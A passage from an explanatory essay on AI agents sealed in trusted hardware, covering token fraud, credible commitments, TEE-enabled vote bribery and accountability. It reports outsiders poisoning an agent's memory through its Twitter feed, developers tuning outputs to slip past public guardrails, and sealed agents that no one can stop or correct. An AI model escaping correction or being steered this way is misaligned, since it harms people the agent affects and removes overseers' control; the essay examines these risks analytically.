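An agent that passes the whole check runs a known program, and its developer cannot log in to its accounts. How useful this is depends on what a person needs. A token buyer wants to avoid being cheated, a lender wants the agent to keep its promises, and someone the agent has harmed wants a person to be held responsible.

### Fraud: what a token buyer can find out

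In the post from Nous Research, Miller and his co-signatories complain that an agent with a human behind it spoils the show, like a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes. They do not present TEE_HEE as protection for investors, and they state in capitals that the experiment has no affiliation with any token. Phala, the company whose software ran the agent, does make a financial claim. Its *TEE Meme Coin Community* calls agents in TEEs "unruggable", after "rug pull", slang for developers taking investors' money and disappearing.

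Prosecutors say that humans posing as AI have already cost investors a lot of money, though in a case that didn't involve cryptocurrency. Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases automatically. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, on charges of securities fraud and wire fraud for allegedly misleading investors about the company's AI. According to the indictment, the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero", Inside Retail reports in *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. CBS News reports the allegation that hundreds of call-centre workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million through his claims about the AI, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

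The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger at the same time. Both cases were dormant in July 2025, when the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reviewed them. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December and that a court released him on a $250,000 bond. At that point nobody had proved the allegations in court.

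One detail of the indictment supports Miller's argument. Saniger allegedly had staff prioritize investors' orders, so an investor who tried the app would have seen it work quickly. Testing from outside failed because the person under suspicion controlled the test. A quote and published code might have exposed a step that sent orders to people. But Nate advertised its technology as proprietary and was unlikely to publish the code. Even if it had, the code might have shown only a call to an outside "checkout service", without revealing the call centre behind it.

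A quote helps even less against exaggeration. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that the advertising company Kubient claimed in its offering documents that its AI tool prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products, but had no data to support the figure. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Attestation could have confirmed that Kubient was running the tool, but not that the tool worked well.

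Buyers in the market for AI agents' tokens may be deceived about at least three things:

- **Who writes the posts.** Attestation can rule out the developer logging in to write them. With an agent built like TEE_HEE, it cannot rule out someone at the company that supplies the model's answers.
- **Who can empty the wallet.** Attestation is most useful here. A developer who never had the key cannot withdraw the money, as long as the hardware holds. A buyer still has to check that the code doesn't pay him a generous fee.
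- **Whether a token is connected to the agent.** Attestation can settle only part of this, as buyers of a token called $TEE had reason to learn.

Somebody created $TEE on Ethereum at 4:45 p.m. on 29 October 2024, 34 minutes after TEE_HEE's makers announced the agent. Phala says its fully diluted valuation reached $45 million. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens that could exist, so it doesn't show how much people invested. Phala also dates it to noon that day, before the token existed, so at least the time is wrong.

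Phala maintains that the token had nothing to do with TEE_HEE or its developers, and that the attestation data makes this easy to verify. That is true only of the claim about TEE_HEE. A reader of the code can see whether the program can create tokens, and anyone can compare the agent's wallet address with the address that created $TEE. But the quote doesn't show who was behind the second address. A developer could run an honest agent in a TEE and then launch a token from a private wallet, and the quote would look the same. There is no evidence that TEE_HEE's developers did this, but buyers had only their word that they hadn't.

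Even a genuine connection wouldn't make the token a good investment. Suppose a developer puts $100,000 in an agent's sealed wallet, creates a billion tokens and keeps 400 million of them in his own wallet. The agent passes every check, but a week later the developer sells all 400 million and the price collapses. He hasn't touched the agent's money, and the token may never have given its holders any claim to it.

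*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) cites a developer who said buyers trust such agents because the agents hold the private keys, so nobody will dump the tokens. But the keys control only the tokens in the agent's own wallet, and other holders can still sell theirs. An honest agent can also be deceived. Another developer described this happening in Spore.fun, an experiment in which sealed agents issue tokens and breed new agents. Outsiders flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent's memory falsely recorded that it owned some.

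### Commitments: making a promise hard to break

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser has made breaking it impossible or costly. Miller described two ways to make one to Zero Knowledge, though he was discussing people's accounts and not AI agents. Someone who promises to send whatever email a smart contract specifies can put down a deposit, which they forfeit unless they prove that they sent the message. Or they can give control of the email account to a TEE that sends the message itself, which Miller called a "proactive guarantee". He thought deposits were complex and expensive, since the deposit has to be worth more than what the person could gain by breaking the promise.

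The same reasoning applies to an agent's treasury. In an invented example, an agent holds $500,000, and its developer expects to earn $200,000 by running it honestly over the coming years. He will lose that income if people learn that he stole from the agent.

| Who can use the key | What he takes | What it costs him | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $500,000 | $200,000 in lost income | $300,000 gain |
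| Only the sealed program | Nothing | $200,000 if someone catches him trying | No gain |
| Only the sealed program, but he can break the hardware for $50,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 gain |

Theft pays when

T > V + C

where T is the treasury, V is what he loses by being known as a thief, and C is the cost of getting the key. When he has the key already, C is zero, and others can safely trust him with up to $200,000. With the key inside hardware that costs $50,000 to break, the limit rises only to $250,000. It is therefore not quite enough to ask whether breaking the hardware costs less than the treasury holds. A treasury of $240,000 would be safe in this example even though the attack costs only $50,000, because the developer would also lose his income.

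That reassurance depends on people blaming him. The blockchain shows that the wallet is empty but not who extracted the key, so he might claim that a hacker did it and keep his customers. V then falls towards zero, and the safe limit towards $50,000. The equipment for the known physical attacks costs under $1,000, so C might be much lower than in this example for a real developer who owns the server and has the skill.

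Miller's reasoning about attackers applies better to small, short-lived secrets than to treasuries. He was discussing auctions that determine the order of blockchain transactions, where bids need to stay secret for perhaps 20 seconds. Even if a chip maker and a cloud company could together break a TEE, he argued, they would not embarrass themselves before their business customers to skim a little from each auction. A treasury key may have to stay secret for years, and anyone who steals it can take everything in the treasury.

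A smart contract can lower the stakes by holding the money and releasing at most $5,000 a day to the agent's key. A developer who spent $50,000 breaking the hardware and lost $200,000 in income would need 50 days of withdrawals to break even. The agent's followers would probably notice well before that, but they could save the remaining money only if the contract let somebody stop the payments.

An agent can also make a binding promise if its program enforces it. A language model may tell a lender that it will never spend more than $5,000 a day, but someone could later persuade it to spend more. If the program blocks any payment that would exceed the limit, the lender can rely on the limit even if that happens.

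A promise not to do something is easier to secure than a promise to do something. A TEE can stop an agent from paying the developer, but it cannot make the agent pay a bill next month if someone has unplugged the machine. The promise also lasts only as long as the code enforces it, which was seven days for TEE_HEE's accounts.

### How the same tool deceives other people

Miller co-wrote the 2018 design for lending accounts by encumbrance, in which a program's rules govern the password. He did not write the two main studies of how people could abuse the technique, but one of his co-authors, the computer scientist Ari Juels, co-wrote both.

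In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues describe a voter, Alice, who creates her voting key inside a TEE that will sign a ballot only for Bob. She can then sell a briber the promise that any vote she casts will be for Bob. The briber checks her TEE's quote, much as a follower checks an agent's. Alice can still use the key for everything else, including her cryptocurrency. The guarantee has the usual gap, since Alice can take the TEE offline and not vote at all, but it is still valuable to the briber.

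This defeats voting systems designed to prevent bribery. Many of them rely on Alice being able to cheat the briber, for example by voting again later, and the TEE prevents that. An ordinary proof that she knows her key doesn't expose the scheme either, because Alice and her TEE can produce that proof together.

Someone can use a TEE against a victim who doesn't know about it. Messaging apps such as Signal are designed to let either person in a conversation forge the transcript, so neither can use it to prove what the other wrote. But Kelkar and colleagues explain that if Alice keeps her message key in a TEE that prevents her from forging messages, she can show a judge that Bob's messages are genuine, while Bob still believes he could deny them.

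Their remedy is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a person could read the whole key and use it for anything. One version uses a small TEE program that hands the key to its owner and certifies that it did. The other uses a cryptocurrency mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted input. The owner must solve a puzzle on the chip within a time limit, and doing so will very probably reveal the key to anyone watching the chip's input.

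TEE_HEE's makers needed evidence that no human could read the key, while Kelkar and colleagues want evidence that a human can. An agent with exclusive control of its key could not pass their test without exposing the key to whoever runs the machine. An election that required the test would therefore exclude honest autonomous agents along with bribed voters.

In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform to show that another common assumption, that each private key has a single owner, is fragile. Miller explained the idea to Zero Knowledge using projects that give away tokens only to ordinary addresses, assuming a real person is behind each one. If an address's key is in a TEE, a program can auction the tokens or divide them among many people while the blockchain still shows one owner. Miller called this kind of delegation "a little bit of a controversial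 topic" and gave vote buying as an example of a market nobody should want. He described the contest between those who enable resale and those who block it as a cat-and-mouse game.

The trick could also hurt token buyers. A founder may reassure them by locking his tokens at an address for a year. If that address's key is in a TEE, he could sell the rights to the tokens today, and the buyers would see no transfer.

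How urgent this is depends on the target. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) examines bribery in DAOs, organisations whose members vote through a blockchain. The paper includes working code for a bribery scheme, on the grounds that the short-term threat is limited. Such schemes work only where voting power is widely spread, which is not the case in most DAOs.

### Accountability: which code acted, and who must answer

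Suppose a sealed agent posts that a healthy bakery is bankrupt, and the bakery loses customers. Without a quote, a developer who wrote the post himself could blame the model, and nobody could prove otherwise. Investigators can use the quote to see which program controlled the account and what instructions it contained. But the bakery's owner needs a person or a company to hold responsible, and the quote identifies a program and a chip maker.

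Miller and his co-signatories say little about how a successful check affects fraud, commitments or accountability. Hu and colleagues discuss this most fully, in a study posted in May 2025 and revised that September. They interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten public recordings, mostly from a 2025 Ethereum summit. Miller spoke on one of the recorded panels, but Hu and colleagues drew the conclusions.

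The interviewees disagreed about what a decentralised agent is. Some described a program that nobody can alter after launch, while others pointed out that most agents still depend on models and platforms that companies run. They built such agents mainly because they distrusted people. One made the surprising claim that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do".

Hu and colleagues' main objection starts from that misplaced confidence. Language models make mistakes, invent facts and can be manipulated. A company can correct or stop an ordinary agent that misbehaves. Sealing a flawed agent can make it more dangerous, because the developers have locked everyone out, including themselves, and the harm may continue. One interviewee's app had already published content that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Hu and colleagues add that a kill switch would defeat the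 purpose, because it leaves a human in control.

The study is good evidence of what builders worry about, but not of how often sealed agents cause harm. The sample is small, the interviewees often recommended one another, and most were developers or industry pioneers. Some also doubted that today's agents are unstoppable. One said most would fail if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

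#### Whether an automatic safeguard is enough

If people can't step in, a developer might seal a safeguard in with the agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, show how to prove that such a safeguard ran. A guardrail is a program that screens what an agent receives and produces. Their system loads a public guardrail into a TEE, which measures it, and then loads the developer's private agent behind it. For each answer, the quote includes

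d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's message and r is the reply. In tests, the check caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the quote and all 100 changes to the reply. Screening messages and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour, though at 19 cents it was still cheap.

The guardrails themselves did much worse. Llama Guard 3, which screens for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The rest would get through with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A fact-checking guardrail called Loki missed 19% of false claims. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test different wordings against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that carries a valid proof and still misleads its readers. They warn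 against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

Nor does it prove autonomy. The agent behind the guardrail stays private, so it might simply pass along text that its developer types.

#### Keeping a person answerable

Since automatic safeguards fail, somebody has to be able to intervene. Hu and colleagues' objection is strongest against agents that nobody can stop, but Miller's argument allows for a developer who can switch an agent off, as TEE_HEE's makers could. A developer could still abuse this power, for example by shutting down a trading agent just before it sells a token he owns. But followers can see that an agent has stopped, whereas they can't tell when someone forges its posts.

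The trigger for the switch also matters. Spore.fun's developers programmed their server to stop any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. That rule removes unpopular agents, but an agent that makes money by lying would keep running.

A time limit, like TEE_HEE's seven days, works even if no one notices a problem. It limits how long a bad agent can stay beyond anyone's control, but the agent could still ruin a small business, such as a bakery, within a week. Public upgrade rules, such as those dstack now supports, allow repairs. One interviewee suggested that the group approving changes could also freeze an agent. A large group may take days to act, however. If the rules name the group's members and require a record of their votes, outsiders can find out who approved a bad change or refused to fix one.

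Hu and colleagues also discuss registries that would give each agent an identity and a trust score. A low score might warn customers away, but an agent feels no shame, and its developer can abandon it and launch another under a new name. The score would be more meaningful if it were tied to the developer.

The simplest reply is for a named person or company to accept responsibility when the agent launches. The deployer could sign a public statement that identifies the agent by its measurement and accounts, which would link the program to somebody a court can reach. This doesn't require giving anyone a password. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team already considered itself legally responsible for its agent because it kept the agent running. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board to guide it.
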